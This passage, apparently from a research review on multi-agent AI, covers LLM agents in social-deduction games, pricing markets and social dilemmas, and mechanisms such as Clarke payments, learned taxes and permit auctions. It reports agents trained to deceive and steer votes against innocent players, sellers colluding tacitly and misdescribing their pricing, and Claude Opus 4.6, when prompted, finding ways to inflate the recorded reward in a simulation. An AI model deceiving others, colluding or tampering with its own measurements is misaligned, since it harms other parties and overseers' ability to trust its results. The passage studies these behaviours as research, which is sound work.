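More specific rewards worked better. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at guessing hidden teams in Avalon rose from about 55 to 78 per cent after training on that task. Other agents trained as a werewolf's secret ally and were rewarded for steering votes towards an innocent player. All five models tested improved at this, three of them only slightly. In a six-player Werewolf game, agents trained together on both skills raised their side's win rate from about 25 per cent to nearly 100.

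Zhang and colleagues also tested prompting without training. Asking agents on the good side to track hidden roles and plan their influence raised Qwen2.5-7B's win rate in Werewolf from 24 to 37 per cent. For Qwen3-4B, asking them only to plan their influence lowered the win rate from 21 to 12 per cent, possibly because the agents became more persuasive about the wrong suspects. Prompting helped much less than training did in the six-player game.

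### Prices set by unlike models

Q-learning sellers usually keep prices high when they train together. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested whether language models from different companies would do the same without any training on profits. Four sellers faced the demand formula from the Q-learning experiments. With that many sellers, the formula gives a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. Lee used low-cost models available in September 2026, with reasoning turned off or set to its minimum, and told each to maximise long-run profit. The sellers could not communicate.

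Lee's collusion index uses profits, so it corresponds to the profit gain in the Q-learning experiments.

| Models running the four sellers | Profit gain | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

The GPT sellers made less than competitive profits because their prices were usually too high. In 14 of 20 runs, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2. The demand formula implies that, compared with competition, buyers lose 1.00 per period at a price of 3 and 0.66 at the monopoly price. A regulator looking for unusually high profits would not find them in the runs that hurt buyers most.

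Mixing models did not reliably protect buyers. The profit gain averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could be due to chance. It was 0.92 in the market that combined Gemini and Claude, and 0.02 in the market with one of each model. Neither result remained statistically significant after Lee corrected for testing seven mixtures.

Gemini always opened at 3.00, the highest average opening price of the four models, and also settled at the highest price. Yet in mixed markets it earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which charged slightly less and took some of its customers. The seller that does most to raise prices may therefore not profit most. There was also little sign that sellers punished undercutting. After the first 30 periods, Gemini sellers responded to a new undercut by cutting their own price only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude sellers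 18 per cent.

### Does more reasoning mean less cooperation?

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reported that such models become free-riders in public-goods games. Tewolde and colleagues tested newer models in 2026 and found that those without reasoning defected too.

Tewolde and colleagues tested models in four one-round dilemmas, including a public-goods game with three players. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B nearly always defected. GPT-4o, from May 2024, cooperated about half the time, but only about 20 per cent of the time in the public-goods game. Gemini 3 Flash defected whether its reasoning was on or off. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that developers may now train even non-reasoning models on text from reasoning models, but they did not test this.

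The prompts in these experiments told each model to maximise its own points. In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, a model that understands the game and follows that instruction has to defect. The results may therefore show that newer models follow instructions better, not that they care less about others. On a scale from 0 per cent for mutual defection to 100 per cent for full cooperation, the models' average payoff rose from 7 per cent in the one-round game to 59 per cent when the game continued for an uncertain number of rounds. Gemini 3 Flash scored 65 per cent without reasoning and 63 per cent with it.

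Reasoning may instead make models more responsive to their situation. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), the reasoning models Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 took more account of their partner's strategy than non-reasoning models. They also cooperated every time in a harmony game, where cooperating is best for both the individual and the group, while the non-reasoning models sometimes failed to.

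Models also vary widely in how much they cooperate when they do not reason. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B this way in several dilemmas. In one, the model cooperated 99.1 per cent of the time when it was given one past round, but only 25.3 per cent when it was given 80. Gemma-3-12B almost always cooperated, however much history it was given.

Comparisons between different companies' models cannot isolate the effect of reasoning, because the companies' training differs in many ways. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found cooperation rates from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Differences between companies explained more of the variation than differences in model size, generation or reasoning ability.

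The evidence on reward training is clearer, because Piche and colleagues started from the same 7-billion-parameter model each time. Training on individual rewards led to defection, while training on summed rewards led to near-perfect cooperation. Prompting alone had less effect. When told to play tit-for-tat, the model without reward training did so in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not cooperate robustly in the other two games.

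Feedback can also change behaviour without changing a model's weights. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro write and revise a program to control all ten agents in Cleanup. Its programs scored 1.79 for efficiency when the feedback contained only the average reward, and 2.75 when the feedback also included efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. The average reward did not show whether too many or too few agents were cleaning.

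These results don't establish how reward training affects the largest models, which developers train on many other tasks. Finding out would require giving one large model the same prompts before and after such training.

### Measuring harm when agents act in words

A language-model agent's explanations of its choices may be evidence of its motives. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) analysed 8,807 private notes that agents wrote before acting. The reasoning model o3 used words such as "leverage" and "negotiate" 373 times. The paper treats this as evidence that o3 withheld help deliberately, but acknowledges that the notes may justify choices rather than cause them. Agents lost nothing by helping in that experiment, so it was not a social dilemma.

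In Lee's markets, the sellers' explanations were sometimes plainly wrong. In four runs, all the Gemini sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit. They described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no seller had reason to leave. DeepSeek sellers described their pricing as tacit collusion even when the prices were close to the competitive level.

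Reward training can make explanations even less informative. In Piche and colleagues' version of GRPO, every token in a successful round gets the same credit, so training would make any explanation in that round more likely, whether or not it influenced the move. Training can also shorten what an agent writes. Zhang and colleagues trained an agent to play the Assassin in Avalon, who can win at the end by identifying the player called Merlin. The agent won more often while writing less, and its messages before the final decision were often just brief agreement.

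An observer also has to check whether a result depends on the wording of the prompt. Garcia Segura and colleagues could set an untrained model's initial cooperation rate at about 75, 50 or 25 per cent by changing only the labels for the two moves. The shaper exploited its partner almost equally well in all three cases, so that finding is fairly robust to the choice of labels. A study that prompts models without training them could lead to opposite conclusions with different labels. Running each test with several labels and phrasings would show how much of the measured harm depends on them.

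Choosing a default action is harder with open-ended text than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where there is only one alternative to defecting. Suppose an agent in Trust-and-Split holds scissors and its partner holds rock. The agent claims that scissors beat rock and asks for all ten coins. Its partner believes this, asks for none and gets 0. The measured harm depends on what the agent would otherwise have done.

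| Default | Partner would have earned | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth and ask for no coins | 100 | 100 |
| Tell the truth and ask for all ten | 50 | 50 |
| Do what it usually does, if it always lies like this | 0 | 0 |

Silence is another possible default. In one of Zhang and colleagues' Avalon tests, the other players voted on a proposed team, read the trained agent's message, and voted again. The change between the votes measures the message's immediate effect, but not its effect on later rounds. In Trust-and-Split, if the agent were silent, its partner would have to guess who valued the coins more, so the measured harm would depend on that guess.

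Regret compares an action with all the alternatives, so an auditor does not have to choose a single default. But a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce about 10^94 different 20-token messages. An auditor could test only a short list, and an agent might appear to have low regret because the list left out a better message.

Agents that write code can also interfere with the measurements. Gallego prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to attack the simulation, and it found five ways to do so. Some raised the recorded reward by up to 59 times and improved the scores on the social measures. An observer would therefore need to calculate harm from a record that the agents cannot change.

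## Mechanisms that learn what to charge for harm

A planner can charge agents for the harm they do instead of changing what they learn from. The Clarke payment sets such a charge for a single decision. Setting charges over many steps is harder because an action also affects what others can do later. The planner may also not know how the world works or what each outcome is worth to each agent. Researchers have designed mechanisms that learn their charges from experience. Some bring a group close to its highest total reward, but a charge can produce good behaviour without equalling the harm done.

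### A payment at every step

Ng and colleagues extend the Clarke payment to agents that interact over many steps. Each step works like this:

1. Every agent reports how much it values each possible joint action.
2. The mechanism carries out the joint action with the highest total reported value.
3. Each agent receives its reward and makes the Clarke payment for that joint action.

An agent's valuation is the total reward it expects up to its planning horizon, minus the payments it expects to make at later steps. The valuation excludes the current payment, which the mechanism calculates from the agents' reports.

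The main example is a factory that has enough raw material to make two units of a product, one per step. Each unit perishes within a step. Three buyers want one unit each and value it at 100, 80 and 60. The first two are already at the factory, while the third will arrive in time for the second step only. The table shows the buyers' valuations at the first step.

| Who gets the first unit | Buyer 1's valuation | Buyer 2's valuation | Buyer 3's valuation | Total |
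|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 120 |
| Buyer 2 | 40 | 80 | 0 | 120 |
| Buyer 3 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

If buyer 1 gets the first unit, buyer 2 will get the second and pay 60 for it, because buyer 3 would otherwise have had it. Buyer 2 values this outcome at 80 − 60 = 20. If buyer 2 gets the first unit instead, buyer 1 will pay 60 for the second and value the outcome at 40. Giving the first unit to buyer 3 wastes it, and buyer 1 would then have to pay 80 for the second, because buyer 2 would otherwise get it.

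The mechanism breaks the tie at random. If it picks buyer 1 to go first, buyer 1 pays 80 − 20 = 60, because buyer 2 gets an outcome worth 20 instead of 80. If it picks buyer 2, buyer 2 pays 100 − 40 = 60. The other buyer pays nothing, so either way buyer 1 is left with 40 and buyer 2 with 20.

Each payment equals the harm that one buyer's demand does to buyer 3. If either buyer 1 or buyer 2 had been absent, a unit would have been left for buyer 3. But the two payments add up to 120, while buyer 3 loses only 60. The mechanism keeps the money, so buyer 3 gets no compensation.

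### What honest reporting requires

The valuations work only if buyers forecast both the mechanism's later choices and their own later payments. In an example from Ng and colleagues, each of three buyers instead assumes that it will get its own way at the second step. Each buyer therefore gives every possible first step the same value, which is 100 for one buyer, 80 for another and 60 for the third. This creates a three-way tie between first steps, so the mechanism may give the first unit to the absent buyer, in which case the group gets product worth 100 instead of 180.

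Suppose instead that the buyers forecast the mechanism's choices correctly but don't subtract their later payments from their valuations. The buyer who goes first then pays nothing, and the one who goes second pays 60. Buyer 2 can break the tie by claiming that going first is worth 81 instead of 80. This costs nothing and leaves it with 80 instead of 20. Subtracting the later payments removes this incentive, because going first no longer saves any money.

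Even with the right valuations, the guarantee that honest reporting is best is weaker over a series of decisions than in a single one. In the ordinary Clarke mechanism, an agent does best by reporting honestly whatever the others report. Ng and colleagues prove only that an agent does best by reporting honestly if all the others do too. The guarantee is weaker because an agent's valuation today depends on what it will have to pay tomorrow, which depends on the others' reports tomorrow.

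The proof also assumes full knowledge of the environment, and the reports can be very large. Seven agents with nine actions each have about 4.8 million joint actions, and each agent would have to assign a value to each one at every step.

### Learning the charges in an unknown world

When agents don't know what outcomes are worth, the mechanism has to try some outcomes to learn their value. The simplest version treats this as a bandit problem, in which a learner sees only the result of the option it chose. The mechanism estimates the value of each option and adds a bonus that shrinks as it tries that option more often.

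For example, a mechanism might give a slot to one agent each round. Agent 1 has had the slot 100 times and found it worth 0.6 on average, while agent 2 has had it four times and found it worth 0.5. If the mechanism adds a bonus of 1 divided by the square root of the number of tries to each average, agent 1 scores 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 and agent 2 scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. Agent 2 has the higher score, so the mechanism gives it the slot to improve its estimate of what the slot is worth to agent 2.

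Charges are harder to set when agents are still learning what a slot is worth to them. If agent 2 pays the 0.6 that agent 1 gives up and the slot turns out to be worth 0.5, agent 2 loses by taking part. Agents may also exaggerate their early results to win more trials, and earlier work that Ng and colleagues cite found it harder to ensure that such learners report honestly, even in the long run.

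The bandit version does not plan ahead. The Markov version does, in a world whose state changes with the agents' actions. A controller chooses the actions in each episode, the agents report their rewards, and each agent pays at the end of the episode. The payment is

best total for the others if this agent's reward did not count − total for the others under the chosen policy.

The controller needs to know what would have happened under policies it would not normally use, so it begins by exploring the world without pursuing any particular reward. It then repeats these steps in every episode:

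1. Use the data collected so far to estimate the policy with the highest total reward.
2. For each agent, estimate the best total the others could get if the planner ignored that agent's reward.
3. Estimate what the others will get under the policy from step 1.
4. Run that policy, charge each agent the difference between the estimates from steps 2 and 3, and add the results to the data.

This takes much less computation than retraining the group once for each agent. With seven agents, the controller solves one planning problem for the whole group and seven more to calculate the charges, all using the same data.

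The method's total regret, compared with a mechanism that had a correct model of the world from the start, grows no faster than T^(2/3) over T episodes. Ignoring constants, this bound is 100 after a thousand episodes and 10,000 after a million, so the bound on average regret per episode falls tenfold, from 0.1 to 0.01. Hedge's would fall about 32-fold over the same range. The guarantee holds when rewards and transitions are linear in features the controller can observe. Ng and colleagues suggest that approximations of AIXI could replace the linear method in more complicated worlds, but they don't test this.

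### A tax planner trained on the total reward

LOPT, the method that Hua and colleagues developed, leaves agents free to choose their own actions and taxes them instead. It aims to learn a Pigouvian tax, which charges an agent for the harm it does to others. A central planner sees the state and everyone's actions, then sets a tax rate and an allowance for each agent. Each agent learns from

own reward − tax rate · own reward + allowance share · total tax collected.

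The planner is a reinforcement learning agent whose reward is the sum of all the agents' original rewards, minus a penalty if taxes and allowances don't balance.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a planner could tax a lone defector at 60 per cent and give the proceeds to the cooperator. The defector would keep 2 of its 5 points, and the cooperator would get 3 instead of 0. If the planner left mutual cooperation and mutual defection untaxed, each player would do better by cooperating, whatever the other did.

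In this example, the tax of 3 equals the cooperator's loss. But any rate above 40 per cent would also make cooperation dominant, so the tax could be anything from just over 2 to 5. The planner doesn't need to tax mutual defection, although each defector then reduces the other's payoff by 4. All these taxes lead to mutual cooperation, so a planner rewarded for the group's total has no reason to choose the one that matches the harm.

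Hua and colleagues argue that a planner that maximises the agents' total reward will learn a tax "qualitatively equivalent" to the optimal one, but their proof leaves out how the agents influence each other. This omission matters because, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a planner can learn whom to tax without learning how much harm they do.

LOPT did well in the games it was tested on. In the Escape Room, the lever-and-door game from the LIO experiments, it reached the maximum total reward with both two and three agents, and it consistently finished in a single step. LIO came close but was less stable.

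In Cleanup, LOPT came close to the best total reward with two agents on both a small map and a larger one. LIO failed to learn an efficient policy in these tests, which, unlike LIO's original tests, let agents turn freely. With five agents on a much larger map, LOPT outperformed ordinary PPO agents and two methods that give agents extra rewards of their own.

The taxes also led the five agents to specialise. In one episode that Hua and colleagues examined, one agent cleaned full-time and received large allowances, two harvested full-time and paid heavy taxes, and the other two divided their time between cleaning and harvesting. The mechanism thus taxed harmful behaviour and rewarded beneficial behaviour, though the amounts may not have matched the size of the harms and benefits.

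The planner can tax an agent only when that agent gets a reward. If no agent eats an apple at a given step, the planner collects no tax and has nothing to pay the cleaners with. The planner also needs to see everyone's true rewards, which is easy only in a simulation.

### Paying an agent to do less harm

A party harmed by an agent can also pay it to stop. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) studies a principal, such as an insurer, that cannot act directly but can offer an agent a payment for each action. The agent's actions affect both parties' rewards and what happens next, and both parties are learning.

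The principal first finds the smallest payment that would persuade the agent to take each action in each state, by repeatedly halving the range of possible payments. For example, suppose an agent gains 0.3 by polluting. It stops polluting when offered 0.5, pollutes when offered 0.25 and stops again when offered 0.375, so the smallest sufficient payment lies between 0.25 and 0.375. After ten offers, the principal knows the payment to within about 0.001.

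The principal then uses a no-regret learning method to decide which actions to pay for. It pays the agent only enough to make up for what the agent gives up, so the principal keeps any gain in the combined reward. Its own interest therefore leads it to choose the actions with the highest combined reward.

Helou proves that the average welfare loss tends to zero if the agent's regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes and the principal sees every state often enough to test its offers. If regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, the theorem allows the error in the estimated payments to shrink in proportion to one over the fourth root of that number. Ignoring constants, the error would be about 0.03 after a million episodes.

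The condition on regret excludes some strategic behavior. For example, an agent could turn down adequate offers to make the principal raise them. This agent would have high regret measured against the offers it received, so the theorem would not cover it.

Helou's simulation tests only part of the method. A Q-learning agent moves along a line and can take a fast, polluting action, a slower one, or a detour that reduces pollution. A fixed subsidy for the detour raised total welfare and reduced pollution. Because the subsidy was set in advance, the experiment shows that a suitable payment works, but it does not show that the principal can learn that payment.

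As with LIO's payments, the smallest sufficient payment measures what the agent gives up. The harm to the principal appears only in the principal's own reward, and neither quantity measures harm to people outside the deal.

### Two refineries and 15,000 permits

Pollution permits put a price on harm without needing a planner who knows its cost. In an example by Ng and colleagues, two refineries earn 20 cents on each litre of fuel and can each make 100 million litres a day. Refinery 2 emits twice as much greenhouse gas per litre as refinery 1. With no charge for pollution, both run at full capacity and emit 302,664 tons a day. Together they earn $40 million a day, but at the example's figure of $190 a ton, their emissions do $57.5 million of damage.

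If a regulator charges $190 per ton of emissions, refinery 1 cuts production to 62.7 million litres and refinery 2 to 50.7 million. Their emissions fall to about 28,000 tons by the paper's formulas, though its text gives 28,682. But the regulator has to know the $190 figure, and finding it takes a lot of economic modelling.

A regulator can cap emissions and let the refineries' bids set the price. Ng and colleagues set the cap at 15,000 tons and sell the permits in five auctions of 3,000 tons each. The higher bidder wins each auction and pays the other refinery's bid, which is the Clarke payment for an auction. The next table shows what happens if each refinery always bids the full profit it would make from the extra fuel.

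| Auction | Refinery 1's bid | Refinery 2's bid | Winner | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8.4m | $6.1m | Refinery 1 | $6.1m |
| 2 | $1.6m | $6.1m | Refinery 2 | $1.6m |
| 3 | $1.6m | $2.4m | Refinery 2 | $1.6m |
| 4 | $1.6m | $0.9m | Refinery 1 | $0.9m |
| 5 | $1.0m | $0.9m | Refinery 1 | $0.9m |

Refinery 1 ends up with 9,000 permits and refinery 2 with 6,000, which is the division that gives them the highest combined profit before payments. They pay $11.2 million in total, or about $747 a permit. (The rounded payments in the table add up to slightly less.)

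These payments overstate the harm that each refinery does to the other. Refinery 1 pays $6.1 million in the first auction because the permits it wins would have been worth that much to refinery 2. But refinery 2 wins the next 3,000 permits and makes the same fuel with them. If the regulator instead applied the Clarke formula once to the final division, refinery 1 would pay $2.14 million, the difference between the $10.58 million refinery 2 could earn with all 15,000 permits and the $8.44 million it earns with 6,000. Refinery 2 would pay $1.39 million, and the two payments together would average about $235 a permit.

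Ng and colleagues then replaced the greedy bidders with two Q-learners. Each could see how many permits both had won so far and could choose from 170 bids. The price depended on what the learners were rewarded for.

| What the bidders maximise | Average price per permit | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from each auction separately (greedy bidding) | $747 | $11.2m |
| Own profit over all five auctions | about $100 | about $1.5m |
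| Joint profit | $0 | $0 |
| Own profit minus the other's profit | about $550 | about $8.3m |

When each learner maximised its own profit, both earned around $9 million, compared with $3.1 million and $5.3 million for the greedy bidders. The learners had an incentive to hold back because a refinery that lost one auction could buy cheaply in a later one.

The joint-profit learners bid zero in the first auction and let a random draw decide the winner. They then took turns so that refinery 1 always finished with 9,000 permits and refinery 2 with 6,000. Production was therefore the same as with greedy bidding, but the refineries paid nothing for their permits. The learners never communicated, but they shared a reward. The result therefore shows what colluding bidders can achieve, but it isn't evidence that self-interested bidders will collude. All the learning experiments used the same random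 seed, so they give little idea of how much the prices would vary.

A high price can also occur in an inefficient market. In one sample run where each learner gained from the other's losses, refinery 1 bought all the permits. It paid $1.9 million for its third set of 3,000, which was worth $1 million to it, because losing the auction would have let refinery 2 earn $4.3 million. The two refineries' combined profit before payments was about $12.4 million, compared with the $19.5 million they could have earned.

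The cap limits pollution to 15,000 tons a day in every case. At $190 a ton, that does $2.85 million of damage a day, whether the refineries pay $11.2 million for their permits or nothing. A regulator who used the permit price to measure harm could conclude that the same pollution was very harmful or harmless, depending on the price. Even honest bids would not show the damage, because they reflect only what the permits are worth to the refineries.

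The Markov mechanism could include the missing harm, because its controller has its own reward, which counts in every agent's charge. If that reward fell by $190 for each ton emitted, each refinery would pay for its emissions above those of an idle plant, and the two refineries could not lower the charge by colluding. But the regulator would again need to know the $190 figure, and the auction was meant to remove that need.

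### Collusion, patience and private information

Clarke payments are vulnerable to collusion because each agent's payment depends on the others' reports. In the tunnel example, if the agent left outside reports zero instead of 90, the winner pays nothing, and the two can share the saving.

Ng and colleagues describe an alternative, the Guaranteed Utility Mechanism, that prevents such collusion. Agents pay each other according to how much each one's reports change the others' expected rewards, so the payments always add up to zero. An agent that reports honestly is guaranteed a fixed expected payoff, whatever the others report. Since these guarantees add up to the highest total the group can achieve, no coalition can do better by lying. Unlike the Clarke payment, however, the mechanism requires the planner to be able to estimate every agent's valuations itself.

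The Markov mechanism requires all agents to have the same planning horizon. The scheme in which agents submit their own valuations allows different horizons, but an agent will not report a loss that lies beyond its own horizon. If the treasure is 100 steps away and the second agent looks only 50 steps ahead, that agent values entering the tunnel at zero. The mechanism then charges the first agent nothing for taking a treasure the second would have valued at 90.

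Ng and colleagues also cite an impossibility theorem for agents that discount the future at different rates. If the group's policy is efficient, meaning no other policy would make some agents better off and none worse off, it ends up as the policy the most patient agent prefers. They leave a fuller study of such groups to future work.

A planner that learns from agents' reports must also keep the agents honest while it learns. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in tasks such as image labelling, where the planner never sees the right answers. Early payments that reward lying or laziness would corrupt the data the planner needs to set later payments. The paper's mechanism therefore starts with payments that make honesty worthwhile across a wide range of possible beliefs, then reduces the payments as it learns more.

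With N agents and T rounds, the extra cost of this caution grows roughly as N√T, and Han and colleagues prove that no mechanism of this kind can do better in the worst case. Their result is encouraging for learned charges but does not cover them directly, for two reasons. The agents in their setting care only about their payment in the current round, so they have no reason to mislead the planner for a later advantage. The payments are also rewards for accurate reports, not charges for harm.

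Agents may also want to keep their valuations private. A variant of the Clarke mechanism picks outcomes at random, favouring those with higher total reported value, so that no single report changes the odds by much. Ng and colleagues show that truthful reporting is still each agent's best strategy. In small groups, though, strong privacy makes the choice almost arbitrary. If the treasure is worth 1 to one agent and 0.9 to the other, and one report can change the odds by a factor of at most 2.7, the mechanism sends in the agent who values it more only 51 per cent of the time.

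### Making agents pay

Ng and colleagues acknowledge that only a platform built for the purpose would force agents to make these payments. Their scheme also requires agents to let the mechanism choose their actions. A marketplace can exclude sellers that refuse these terms, but a powerful AI system operating elsewhere could ignore the mechanism.

Agents might join willingly if they gained by it. Ng and colleagues prove that an agent never expects to end up with less than zero if everyone is honest and no agent puts a negative value on any outcome. But an agent may get more than zero outside the mechanism. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player that exploits a cooperator gets 5, while the Clarke mechanism leaves it with 1. The agents that do the most harm may therefore have the most to lose by joining.

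Ng and colleagues apply their scheme to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI system that turns every available resource into paperclips. As production threatens the other agents, they place more value on stopping it, while each extra paperclip is worth less to the maker. Eventually stopping is worth more to the other agents combined than continuing is to the maker, and the mechanism halts production. Ng and colleagues accept that this argument requires several agents of roughly equal power. If one agent's welfare outweighs everyone else's combined, the mechanism will let that agent continue.

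The full scheme is proposed as a benchmark for mechanisms that would be easier to use, such as ones that recommend a joint action without enforcing it or use payments to steer agents towards better behaviour.
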